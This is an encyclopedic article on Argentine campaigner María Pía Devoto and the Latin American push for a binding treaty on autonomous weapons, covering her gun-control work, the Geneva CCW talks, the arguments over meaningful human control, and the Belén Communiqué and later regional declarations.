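# María Pía Devoto and the Latin American campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

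## Who María Pía Devoto is and how she came to autonomous weapons

María Pía Devoto is an Argentine disarmament campaigner who has directed the Asociación para Políticas Públicas (APP), a non-governmental organisation that developed around gun control. She wants a binding international treaty on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Such a treaty would place legal duties on the states that join it, unlike a declaration or a code of conduct.

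In a February 2020 interview with the Argentine news agency Télam, which ran as Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020), Devoto said that "our countries", meaning Latin American states, should lead the international negotiations for a ban. She said it is completely unacceptable to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. The treaty is meant to apply worldwide, unlike the 1967 agreement that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. A regional treaty would leave out the United States, Russia, China and Israel, which are among the states most reluctant to accept limits.

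### The weapons and the talks about them

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* defines the term in nearly the same way and adds that some such systems have existed for years, though within narrow limits of type, place and running time. The software can run in a tank, a fighter jet or a warship as well as in a robot that looks like a person.

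Two examples Devoto gave Télam show that the campaign's definition depends on whether a person picks the target, not on how far away that person is or how sophisticated the machine is. South Korea had developed a stationary sentry robot that could identify, track and shoot intruders, and the campaign counted it as a "precursor" of the weapons it feared. It did not count the American drone that had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani a few weeks before the interview, because a human had operated it, even if from thousands of kilometres away.

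The word "precursor" made sense in 2020, when the campaign was talking about "fully autonomous weapons". Télam reported that these did not yet exist, although Vanina Martínez, a computer scientist it interviewed alongside Devoto, thought the money and computing power to build them were already available. Under the broader definition above, a sentry that fires on its own sensor readings is already an autonomous weapon, so the amount of control a person keeps over a weapon matters more than what it is called.

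The campaign's standard is meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, limit and answer for each use of force. The control must be meaningful because someone who approves every target a screen proposes, without the time or information to judge it, has control in name only. Devoto told Télam that she did not object to some autonomy in weapons as long as meaningful human control remained over "critical functions", which in this debate usually means selecting and attacking targets. She would presumably accept a drone that lands itself. In October 2023, she was still calling the standard the key to what the campaign was demanding, in an interview at the United Nations in New York for La Marea's *La batalla contra los robots asesinos (1)*.

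Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and since 2017 they have held formal talks in a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name consists largely of state delegations. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a text that all the others support. Human Rights Watch (2018), addressing the group that April, welcomed the number of speakers who had already backed a binding agreement. By the time of the Télam interview, 30 countries, including Argentina, had declared their support for a ban, but the talks had still not produced a treaty.

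### Guns in Argentina

In a profile by Masters (2022), Devoto names a much older kind of weapon as what drives her: "I'm an activist, I'm a feminist, of course, but my 'cause' is guns". The profile appears in *Fuerza en la diversidad*, a collection of interviews with members of the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA). The Spanish word she used, *armas*, can mean any kind of weapon, but the conversation was about firearms.

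APP dates from 2002, just after Argentina's economic and political collapse. With other organisations, it created the Red Argentina para el Desarme, the Argentine disarmament network, which took shape in 2004. La Marea calls Devoto the network's founder. Argentines then legally owned about 1.2 million guns, and about as many circulated illegally. In 2003, gunshot wounds killed ten people a day. The network drafted laws and took them to parliament and to ministers, with what Devoto calls very small successes. She told IANSA that officials received the campaigners politely, "blah, blah, blah", but did not really see the problem.

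In July 2006 a man opened fire at random on a busy street, killed a university student named Alfredo Marcenac, wounded six other people and walked away. Marcenac's middle-class parents joined the campaign that followed. The gunman owned his weapon legally, which made it hard to treat the killing as a matter of criminals and smuggled guns. On 9 August, Kirchner presented the government's gun control policies at the presidential palace. His guests included organisations that he said fought "permanently" against violence (Kirchner 2006, *Palabras del presidente Néstor Kirchner en el acto de presentación*). That month a bill for a voluntary gun surrender programme, which later became Law 26.216, went to Congress.

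The network worked closely with the government on the text and then with the agency that ran the scheme. People could hand in a gun for payment, with no questions asked, and Devoto thought the anonymity mattered a lot in small towns. The network also asked mothers to persuade their sons to give up their guns. Devoto made no concession to the complaint that this relied on a traditional idea of women's place in the family. She said the approach worked, citing the network's survey, in which people reported that they had come because their mother asked them to.

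Between 2007 and 2015 the programme collected and destroyed more than 300,000 guns, about one in eight of those estimated in 2004. That is a large number for a voluntary scheme. Masters gives no figure for gun deaths afterwards, so the total is better evidence of the programme's reach than of lives saved. In 2013 the World Future Council, a foundation that gives prizes for good laws, joined the UN's disarmament office and the Inter-Parliamentary Union in honouring the Argentine government for its disarmament work. Devoto attended the ceremony on behalf of civil society.

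### The arms trade

A buyback does little to stop new weapons arriving from abroad, and gun campaigners had been working at the United Nations for some time. In January 2006, according to a UN press release, IANSA members spoke to the committee preparing a review of the UN's programme against the illicit trade in small arms. They covered the human impact of the weapons, norms and regulations, and accumulation and misuse. IANSA, Amnesty International and Oxfam were also campaigning together for an Arms Trade Treaty, which would set common rules for international arms transfers.

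As part of that effort, APP organised a series of workshops in Buenos Aires with Parliamentarians for Global Action and the Canadian group Project Ploughshares. Control Arms, the coalition behind the treaty campaign, gives the dates as 29 and 30 March but no year. It was probably 2012, because participants urged states to adopt the treaty "this July" and the UN conference called to negotiate it met in July 2012. Legislators, officials and specialists attended from the countries of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Roberto García Moritán, the Argentine ambassador who had chaired the UN negotiations until then, prepared them for the conference by explaining the rules of procedure, the possible outcomes and the difficulties for Latin America.

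One of the speakers was Margarita Stolbizer, a member of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, who argued for an international standard to keep weapons from criminals, terrorists and drug traffickers. Ten years later, in a draft declaration on autonomous weapons, Stolbizer, El Sukaria and colleagues (2022) asked the chamber to express deep concern about weapons that could attack without human intervention. It is unclear whether APP had any role in the draft, but the two causes were reaching some of the same legislators.

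The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, requires governments to consider, before approving an arms export, the risk that someone will use the weapons for serious gender-based violence, among other risks, and to refuse the export if that risk is overriding. Devoto defended the treaty before the UN Security Council on 22 November 2021, at a debate on arms trafficking that Mexico had called. A United Nations summary lists her as a member of the Control Arms Governance Board. Her full speech is in the official record, the UN Security Council's *8909e séance* (2021), S/PV.8909.

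She was speaking for Control Arms, a coalition of 150 organisations, so the positions are the coalition's and only by extension hers. She did not mention autonomous weapons in the speech. She praised the treaty as the first worldwide agreement to restrict the arms trade on the basis of human rights law and the law of war. She also complained that UN member states and non-state groups were breaking the Council's arms embargoes, and cited UN experts who had described the one on Libya as "totally ineffective". Control Arms wanted more regular sanctions against those who undermined embargoes. Devoto told the Council that it had the tools, knowledge and experience, and lacked only the political will.

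By November 2021 Devoto had already hosted an international meeting against killer robots, yet in the IANSA interview of that year and in New York she talked about guns and the arms trade. She seems to have added autonomous weapons to the work she was already doing, rather than left one cause for the other. She doesn't explain when or why in either the IANSA profile or the Télam interview.

### APP, SEHLAC and the coalition

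Three organisations support her work on autonomous weapons. The Argentine one, APP, belongs to Seguridad Humana en Latinoamérica y el Caribe (SEHLAC), a regional network that non-governmental organisations created in 2008 to coordinate their work on armed violence and humanitarian problems. SEHLAC belongs to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition formed in October 2012. The coalition now has more than 300 member organisations, according to its *About Us* page.

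SEHLAC's members include the Campaña Colombiana Contra Minas, which campaigns against landmines, and individuals such as Cristian Wittmann, a doctor of law from the Brazilian university UNISINOS. The network works on more than autonomous weapons. Wittmann lists it among the organisations steering the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the coalition behind the treaty banning them.

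SEHLAC has more weight within Stop Killer Robots than ordinary members do because it sits on the Steering Committee, the coalition's main leadership and decision-making body. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) lists six international organisations, four national ones and one regional network, SEHLAC. The committee has since grown from eleven seats to twelve, and SEHLAC is still its only regional network. Latin American campaigners therefore have a say in the worldwide strategy and also carry it out at home. The Colombian landmine campaign, rather than Devoto, represented SEHLAC on the committee in 2018 and does so on the present list.

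Her titles need dates, because writers often repeat old ones. In February 2020, Télam called her director of APP, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Global meeting in Buenos Aires* called her SEHLAC's coordinator. In 2022 she represented civil society on the board of the Parliamentary Forum on Small Arms and Light Weapons, an association of legislators. In 2024 La Marea called her head of "public policies" at SEHLAC, which seems to confuse the two organisations' names. She is probably no longer SEHLAC's coordinator, because UNLIREC, the UN's disarmament centre for Latin America and the Caribbean, names María Eugenia Villarreal in that post in a list of experts. The list mentions a book from 2025, so it dates from that year or later.

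### From guns to killer robots

These causes share the idea of humanitarian disarmament, that a weapon should be judged by the harm it does to people. Traditional arms control between the great powers focused instead on whether a weapon, or a limit on it, would upset the balance between them. The best-known successes of the humanitarian approach are the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, and several organisations on the Steering Committee worked on one or both. Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) grouped the new campaign with two other humanitarian disarmament campaigns, against the use of explosive weapons in towns and against nuclear arms.

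Much of what Devoto said about autonomous weapons resembles her work on guns. The Arms Trade Treaty appealed to Control Arms because it tied the movement of weapons to the law of war and to human rights, and the campaign against killer robots asks for a legal limit on similar grounds. Devoto also linked both kinds of weapons to gender. She had told IANSA that people associate guns with masculinity and power, and at the Buenos Aires press conference in 2020 she and her fellow speakers warned that armed forces or others could use autonomous weapons for gender-based violence. In both campaigns she went directly to ministers and legislators to ask for legal rules.

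A ban on autonomous weapons differs from these earlier measures at least as much as it resembles them. The Arms Trade Treaty regulates the sale of weapons that remain legal, and the Argentine buyback paid people to give up guns that many of them owned legally. In 2020 Devoto was asking states to forbid a type of weapon before anyone had fielded it. Her model was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to in advance because they expected the harm to be excessive.

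Such a request can't draw on the kind of evidence that had moved Argentina. The disarmament network could cite ten deaths a day, yet ministers offered little more than courtesy until the Marcenac shooting. In 2020, the evidence against killer robots consisted of a South Korean sentry robot and a forecast of future weapons. By the time La Marea published its interview with Devoto, it could report that autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons already existed and had been used in some cases.

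## Devoto's case for a binding treaty and the case against it

Devoto's own arguments about autonomous weapons come mainly from the 2020 Télam and 2023 La Marea interviews, each of which contains only a few sentences from her. SEHLAC has also made statements on the subject at UN meetings, but usually through someone else. Camilo Serna spoke for the network in Geneva on 13 April 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a speaker list kept by a women's peace organisation. An unnamed man spoke for it that August, and Reaching Critical Will recorded unnamed men speaking for it in March 2019 and September 2020. Two women and a man spoke for the network at UN consultations in New York in May 2025, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) does not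 name them. One of the women could have been Devoto, but the list does not confirm it.

### Who makes the decision

Devoto's central objection is that nobody should delegate the decision to kill to a machine. She seems to regard this as wrong in itself, however accurate the machine is, and she gave Télam no further reason. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the coalition, did give one in Geneva in August 2018, arguing that weapons which base life-and-death decisions on algorithms treat people as objects and fail to respect their dignity. It applied this argument to combatants as well as civilians. The law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants, so the objection in their case is to the way they are killed.

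At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, the United States delegation rejected the premise, saying that "machines do not make decisions". In its view, people set the criteria and the machine compares its sensor data with them. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) records the remark. Mary Wareham coordinated the campaign at the time, so her reports on the Geneva meetings are a campaigner's notes, although she often quotes the delegations directly.

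The American point is a partly valid objection to the word "delegate", because a commander who sends out a weapon programmed to attack radar stations has made a decision. But the commander has chosen a type of target, and perhaps an area and a time limit, without choosing the particular target the weapon will hit. The longer the weapon runs and the wider the area it covers, the less that first decision determines who dies. In April 2018 Human Rights Watch (2018) asked for human control over the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks. It added that holding a person responsible for a robot's unforeseeable actions would be legally difficult and often unfair.

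So the two sides disagree about how specific a human decision has to be. A treaty would have to settle that question, which Devoto's moral principle leaves open.

### Compassion, context and precision

Devoto told Télam that robot soldiers cannot feel compassion or analyse the context of a complex and changing situation, although some people point out that they also don't feel hunger, sleepiness or pain.

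Compassion matters here because soldiers sometimes spare enemies they could lawfully shoot, and no rule would make a machine do the same. But soldiers also kill out of fear and revenge. In 2014 Spain's delegation noted the argument that autonomous weapons would remove anger, hate and panic along with pity and empathy. At the same meeting the American roboticist Ronald Arkin called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain". He thought that machines could eventually "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of" and so save civilian lives. Arkin considered a ban premature, but he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions, and he opposed fielding any weapon that could not comply with the law of war.

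Devoto's point about context is a claim about what machines can do, and it was easier to defend in 2014, when the French roboticist Raja Chatila told delegates that understanding realistic, changing situations in real time was not achievable in the near future. Software has improved a great deal since then. If a permanent ban is justified by the limits of machines, its supporters have to defend it again with every new generation of them, which is a good reason for the campaign to put the moral argument first. Better software does not remove the worry raised by Vanina Martínez, the computer scientist whom Télam interviewed with Devoto. Notife quotes her warning that attackers can hack any such program and that a programming error passed on to a weapon would cause a disaster.

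Opponents argue that autonomy could make weapons more precise and reduce civilian casualties. The United States cited both benefits in April 2016 when it spoke favourably of growing autonomy in weapons, and Israel mentioned possible humanitarian advantages. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, also listed sixteen states, including these two, as affirming that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The benefits were therefore predictions, as was much of the harm that campaigners feared. The argument was still part of the debate in 2024, when *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (United Nations, 2024), the UN Secretary-General's summary of states' views, covered possible advantages as well as concerns.

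Part of the precision argument is compatible with Devoto's position, because she accepts autonomy outside the critical functions. She would presumably accept a missile that steers itself more accurately towards a target a person has chosen. The conflict arises when removing the person improves the result, for example because a human cannot react in time. Devoto did not discuss such cases in either interview. The coalition's dignity argument would still apply if the target were a person, but it would do little to persuade someone who simply wants the option that kills the fewest civilians.

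### The soldier who does not sleep

In October 2023, Devoto explained to La Marea why the treaty had stalled. She said the countries that had invested heavily in autonomous weapons resisted it most because they saw the advantage of making them fully autonomous. According to Devoto, they call such a weapon "the soldier who does not sleep", who is never hungry and can withstand radiation and extreme temperatures.

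Devoto was describing why these weapons attract armed forces, without justifying them. Her point is fair, but a state with an interest in a weapon may still have a sound argument for it. Investment also doesn't explain all the resistance to a treaty. In 2016 the Netherlands opposed deploying weapons without meaningful human control but could not support a moratorium. In 2018 about two dozen states, most of them European, told the Geneva meeting that they saw no need for new law at that point. Some of them may have had military plans in mind, but many were probably just unconvinced.

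### Whether existing law is enough

In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2020), Wareham argued that the choice of a regulatory response depends on whether existing international law is sufficient. Those who think it is have a serious case. The law of war governs every attack, whatever the weapon. Commanders must aim only at combatants and military objectives, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Anyone who launches a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians already breaks these rules. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to review the legality of new weapons. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat these duties or forbid weapons that could be used lawfully.

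The Czech Republic took roughly this position in 2014, saying that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal and that armed forces might use them within existing law. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey told the 2016 meeting that existing law was sufficient. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) states that in April 2018 France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law. The United States could also point to a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats said that the directive neither encouraged nor prohibited the development of these weapons, but set out what the acquisition process required.

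Pakistan, which wants a ban, gave what is probably the best practical reply. It pointed out in 2014 that each state carries out Article 36 reviews alone, while the problem calls for a multilateral solution. A government that wants a weapon judges it by its own reading of the law. China noted the same year that a state can hardly review such a system without knowing what it is supposed to evaluate.

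The coalition's reply draws on the Martens Clause, a provision in law-of-war treaties since 1899 that protects people under "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. In August 2018 Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would offend that conscience. As evidence, it noted that a majority of CCW states had called for a binding instrument, in national or group statements, and that states had virtually unanimously stressed human control. The second point is weaker evidence because some states disputed the term. The United States preferred "human judgment" to the campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control", which it said did not capture all the human activity involved in developing and using a weapon. India called human control a "vague concept", as did Pakistan, which feared that states would adopt it as a substitute for a ban.

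Devoto did not answer the legal objection in either interview, but her position suggests an answer. Existing law covers most harm to civilians, at least on paper, but its general rules on attacks do not expressly ban letting a machine choose whom to kill. Whether the law is sufficient therefore depends on whether one accepts the moral claim that letting a machine do this is wrong in itself. In Argentine legal scholarship, Porcelli (2021), in *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la robótica en los conflictos armados*, treats the ability of these weapons to comply with humanitarian law as the main problem, and her subtitle refers to the "(in)sufficiency" of that law's standards.

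The dispute extends to the wording of the Geneva group's draft, known as the rolling text. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked states to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of one part. The phrase implies that the measures listed there are not legal duties, and the coalition wants states to negotiate the whole text into a binding treaty.

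### The blinding laser precedent

Devoto's comparison with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers was already common in Geneva when she used it in speaking to Télam. Delegates referred to it repeatedly in 2014, and in 2016 Costa Rica said that states should prohibit autonomous weapons "before they are built", as they had done with the lasers. The ban is an attractive precedent because states adopted it within the CCW, as Protocol IV, before armies had blinded soldiers on a large scale.

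The Czech delegation objected in 2014 that autonomous weapons were, in Wareham's summary, "nothing like blinding lasers", and the objection has considerable merit. A blinding laser is a particular device with one cruel effect, and armies had other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomy is a function that software can add to a drone, a gun turret or a submarine. Its military value may be large, as Devoto's own account of the sleepless soldier suggests, so states would give up much more by renouncing it than they did by renouncing blinding lasers.

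The text of Protocol IV supports the analogy somewhat better than this suggests. States banned only laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, and left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs or disabling optical equipment. They could, in principle, treat autonomy the same way by prohibiting certain uses rather than the technology itself. This would be harder because a laser's power and purpose are largely built into the device, whereas the same armed drone may need a person's approval to attack on one mission and not on the next.

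Protocol IV is also a narrower precedent than the campaign needs. It prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their development or production. Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that, for the coalition, requiring meaningful human control meant prohibiting the development, production and use of weapons without it. China said in April 2018 that it supported a ban on use alone. Campaigners had reason to find that inadequate, since an army could stockpile the weapons and activate them in a war, but China's position was closer to Protocol IV than theirs was.

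In 2020 Devoto called the ban she wanted "preventive", a word that also fits less well now. La Marea later described weapons that include drones, ships and submarines, and armed forces have since used semi-autonomous weapons with AI in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. A treaty can no longer come before all weapons of this kind, but in many semi-autonomous systems a person still approves the attack, so it could still come before the most worrying weapons are widespread.

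This weakens the laser analogy more than it weakens the case for a treaty. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions came after decades of use, and campaigners could show governments the injuries these weapons had caused. But waiting has meant that more states now have weapons and investments to protect.

### What a treaty would ban and what it would regulate

If autonomy is sometimes acceptable, a treaty has to separate the acceptable cases from the rest. The two-tier approach does this by banning some autonomous weapons outright and putting conditions on the others. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked for a treaty of "prohibitions and regulations" as early as the April 2018 meeting. Bonnie Docherty welcomed the same structure in the draft text on 1 September 2026, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental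 Experts* (2026).

A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would probably belong in the regulated tier. It attacks objects, usually over open water, and the crew can limit how long it operates and switch it off. A treaty could make those limits compulsory. Campaigners want the prohibited tier to cover weapons such as a drone that searches a town for people who match a stored profile and attacks them without anyone choosing each one.

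The draft before the group in March 2025 addressed the second case indirectly. One provision would have restricted use to objects that are "military objectives by nature". A tank qualifies, but a school where soldiers are sleeping does not, because it becomes a military objective only through its use. Nor does a person, who is not an object. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed this attempt to address anti-personnel systems, but urged states to make the rules on them explicit. The South Korean sentry robot shows why explicit rules matter. It guards a fixed place, which makes it easier to control than a roaming drone, but its targets are people. If it fired based on sensor readings alone, an explicit rule against anti-personnel systems would prohibit it, while a treaty that limited only place and time might allow it. If a soldier had to approve every shot, it would not meet the definition of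 an autonomous weapon.

Devoto did not endorse this scheme in either interview, but her 2020 remark about accepting some autonomy is compatible with it. A requirement of meaningful human control leads to something similar, because weapons that cannot meet the requirement become illegal and the others must meet conditions. But Télam presented her as campaigning for a prohibition. The wording "prohibitions and regulations" gives governments more room to argue about which tier a weapon belongs in.

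### Definitions and verification

Opponents have long argued that states cannot regulate what they have not defined. In 2014 the United States called it "imprudent if not impossible" to define lethal autonomous weapons at that stage, and said there were "no clean dividing lines" along the spectrum of autonomy. France also considered a definition premature, and the Czech delegation asked whether states knew what they wanted to ban. These doubts were reasonable at a first meeting, when most delegations considered such weapons a future development.

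The coalition has replied to these objections. In April 2018 Human Rights Watch warned states not to be distracted by "lengthy discussions of acceptable technology" and asked them to focus on the weapons that caused concern. The campaign also thought that negotiators could best define human control while writing the treaty. This approach carries some risk, because states would begin negotiating without knowing how much they would give up, but treaties are often negotiated that way.

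The objection has lost much of its strength since then. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) judged that the draft's description of these weapons captured their general elements well. It wanted to delete "lethal", which Switzerland had questioned the need for ten years earlier, and it worried that "identify" could narrow the definition. The campaign had itself included identifying targets in its 2018 list of critical functions. The word adds protection in a list of tasks that people must control, but in a definition it might allow a state to argue that a weapon which fires at any moving heat source has not "identified" anything and so falls outside the treaty.

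The difficulty of verification remains a stronger objection. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a legal and an illegal drone may be a setting in its software. La Marea reported that robot manufacturers use confidentiality clauses to avoid explaining how far their products can act without supervision and what modifications buyers can make. Brendan Schulman, a vice-president of the robotics company Boston Dynamics, told the magazine that his firm could disable a misused robot by refusing to renew its software licence. He meant this as reassurance, but it also shows how much a robot's behaviour can change without any visible alteration.

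Devoto did not address verification in either interview. The laser protocol she cites as a precedent has no inspection system, which suggests that states can agree to a ban without one, though they had less reason to cheat on blinding lasers. Télam quoted a 2015 open letter in which scientists predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no expensive or scarce raw materials and would soon reach the black market. The scientists offered this as a reason to act early, but it also makes a ban harder to enforce, because a treaty among governments would need controls on components, software and sales to keep the weapons from armed groups.

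## Whether Latin America can lead: from Buenos Aires to the Belén Communiqué

In February 2020, Devoto told Télam that "our countries" should lead the negotiations. Argentina supported a ban at the time, but the region's governments had never met to discuss one. Since then, Costa Rica, Brazil and Mexico have done much of what she asked for, while her own government has moved in the opposite direction.

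### The appeal in Buenos Aires

The interview coincided with the coalition's second global meeting, which APP hosted in Buenos Aires from 26 to 28 February 2020. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots says Devoto led the local team that organised it. More than 80 campaigners came from 35 countries, eleven of them Latin American, to discuss what a treaty should contain and how to get one.

At the opening press conference, Devoto spoke alongside four other women, including Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. They asked Argentina's newly elected government and others in Latin America to help launch negotiations. That week, a small delegation of campaigners met the defence minister, Agustín Rossi, the deputy foreign minister, Pablo Tettamanti, and two leading members of the Senate's foreign relations committee, Jorge Taiana and Dalmacio Mera. The Senate issued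 a proclamation welcoming the meeting, and the science ministry provided the venue.

This was a warmer reception than Devoto's gun control network had received in its early years, but the campaign reported no promise from the government to start an initiative. The offers to convene other states had come from outside Latin America, at a symposium in Rio de Janeiro that SEHLAC attended a week earlier. Japan announced a regional meeting for that December, and Austria announced an international one in Vienna for 2021.

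The campaigners also held a closed discussion with diplomats from Argentina and Paraguay about the limits of the Geneva talks and ways of negotiating a ban elsewhere. Devoto later did some of her best-documented lobbying in Paraguay.

### Lobbying Paraguay

In September 2022 Devoto visited Paraguay and joined a panel after a screening of *Immoral Code*, a documentary about killer robots. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group and member of the coalition, organised the screening. According to its *Killer Robots: Attack on our borders* (2023), TEDIC used her visit to arrange talks with the interior and foreign ministries and members of the legislature about Paraguay's position.

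A second round followed in 2024, after the UN asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons. TEDIC invited the National Defence Council, the defence and foreign ministries and the science committees of both chambers to a joint working group. On 10 April Devoto spoke to the group by video link about the ethical and social problems and the part Paraguay could play. TEDIC's *We urge Paraguay and UN member states to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024) credits her with laying the groundwork for the debate, though TEDIC is an ally. It still calls her SEHLAC's coordinator, so she held the post at least until then.

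The results were modest. A deputy, Raúl Benítez, became the first Paraguayan legislator to sign the coalition's pledge to support a treaty, and the minister who heads the defence council travelled to a conference on the subject in Vienna at the end of April. But Paraguay was not among the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. Two visits, one by video, were unlikely to decide a country's foreign policy, and this kind of lobbying depends on officials who may soon change jobs.

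### The Costa Rica conference

Costa Rica's government finally brought the region together. With FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, it held a conference in San José on 23 and 24 February 2023 on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, published by Just Security, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called it the region's first intergovernmental meeting on the subject.

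Thirteen countries from elsewhere sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russia and the United States were two of the firmest opponents of a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), both told the delegates that their institutions wanted binding rules.

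The outcome was the Belén Communiqué, whose central commitment is to work together to "promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", with both prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons. The states called meaningful human control "paramount" for preventing the further dehumanisation of war and keeping individuals and governments accountable. They also invoked the Martens Clause and said that the international community had to develop and strengthen the law, so they did not accept that existing rules were enough. The region's governments had adopted the campaign's position on each of these points, including its wording on human control.

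The communiqué contains no draft treaty, no timetable and no definition of the weapons that states should prohibit. It names no forum for negotiations, referring only to the CCW and "other multilateral fora". Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago were willing to use other venues, including the UN General Assembly. The British organisation Article 36 acknowledged in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) that the text set no specific roadmap, but valued it for normalising political work outside the CCW and for involving Caribbean states that do not belong to that convention. The vagueness probably helped, since a government could sign without deciding whether to move negotiations out of the CCW in Geneva.

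### How many states signed

Accounts of the conference give different numbers of states. According to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, which carries a statement by New Zealand campaigners, 33 states issued the call, but only 29 from the region took part. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* also gives 33, while Docherty and Wareham write "over 30".

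Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 independent states. The four missing from Scoop's list of participants are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. If the figure of 33 endorsements is right, these four endorsed the communiqué without attending, which is quite possible. But Docherty and Wareham also say that "nearly every country" in the region endorsed it, which suggests that at least one did not, so "more than 30" is the safest number. Nicaragua is the most likely exception, because it abstained on UN resolutions about autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025.

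Shortly before the governments met, the coalition held a conference in Costa Rica, its first global in-person gathering since the pandemic, with 68 campaigners from 29 countries. At the closing session, the deputy foreign minister, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told them that "we cannot wait any longer", as Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* reports.

None of these accounts mentions Devoto. She may well have been there, given SEHLAC's place in the coalition, but there is no basis for crediting her with the communiqué. Docherty was the named campaigner who addressed the governments, and Costa Rica did the diplomatic work. Still, the region did in 2023 what Devoto and her fellow speakers had asked of it in 2020.

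### Two weaker texts in the same month

On 16 February 2023, a week before the Belén conference, the United States proposed a political declaration on the military use of AI, which the State Department described as "non-legally binding guidelines". The same day, the Netherlands issued a "call to action" on responsible military AI at the close of a conference it had hosted with South Korea in The Hague. According to the call, adopting AI too slowly could put armed forces at a disadvantage, and adopting it too early could cause harm. The Dutch government said 57 countries endorsed it.

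Docherty and Wareham thought the Belén Communiqué much stronger than the other two texts because it alone called for new law. They feared that the others could even encourage investment in the weapons. The communiqué's wording was stronger, but the American declaration came from a government that builds such weapons and could change its own practice immediately, while the Latin American and Caribbean states that met in Costa Rica were demanding rules mainly for other countries' arsenals.

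### From one communiqué to several

Over the following months other regional bodies took up the subject. On 25 March 2023 the heads of state and government at the Ibero-American Summit, which includes Spain and Portugal, issued the *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023). It repeated much of the Belén text and has higher political rank than a communiqué by delegates, but its signatories promised to promote "the negotiation" of a binding treaty and left out the word "urgent". It is unclear whether anyone insisted on the change.

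*Regulating autonomous weapons* (Orr, 2023) lists three further texts from that year: a resolution of the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, a communiqué by the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament. It is a speech that Sophie Orr, the ICRC's regional director for the Americas, gave to a Caribbean Community (CARICOM) conference in Port of Spain. She urged the delegates to support a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and another on those that target people.

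The Caribbean states adopted a declaration on 6 September that committed them to work towards a treaty prohibiting uncontrollable weapons and those "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and regulating the rest. This filled a gap that the governments had left at Belén. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 15 endorsing states. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* also quotes delegates' worries about criminals and terrorists obtaining the weapons, and about the weapons being used in policing and at borders. These dangers are more immediate for small countries that are unlikely to fight a conventional war. Stop Killer Robots was a partner in the conference, so campaigners as well as governments contributed to the result.

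The Belén Communiqué had its clearest practical effect at the UN General Assembly. In September 2023 Costa Rica told the assembly that it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico, in keeping with what the states had agreed at Belén. The assembly has adopted a resolution on the subject every year since.

### Who signed in September 2025

Two years later, at the Geneva talks in September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of a much wider group of 39 parties to the CCW and three observer states. The 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft, known as the rolling text, and welcomed its two-tier approach. Twelve of them were Latin American: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay.

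Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) is weaker than the Belén Communiqué in one respect. It refers throughout to "an instrument" and never calls it legally binding. It also uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where the Belén text has meaningful human control. This wording may have helped it attract states with large arms industries, such as Germany, Italy and even France, which firmly opposed new law in 2018.

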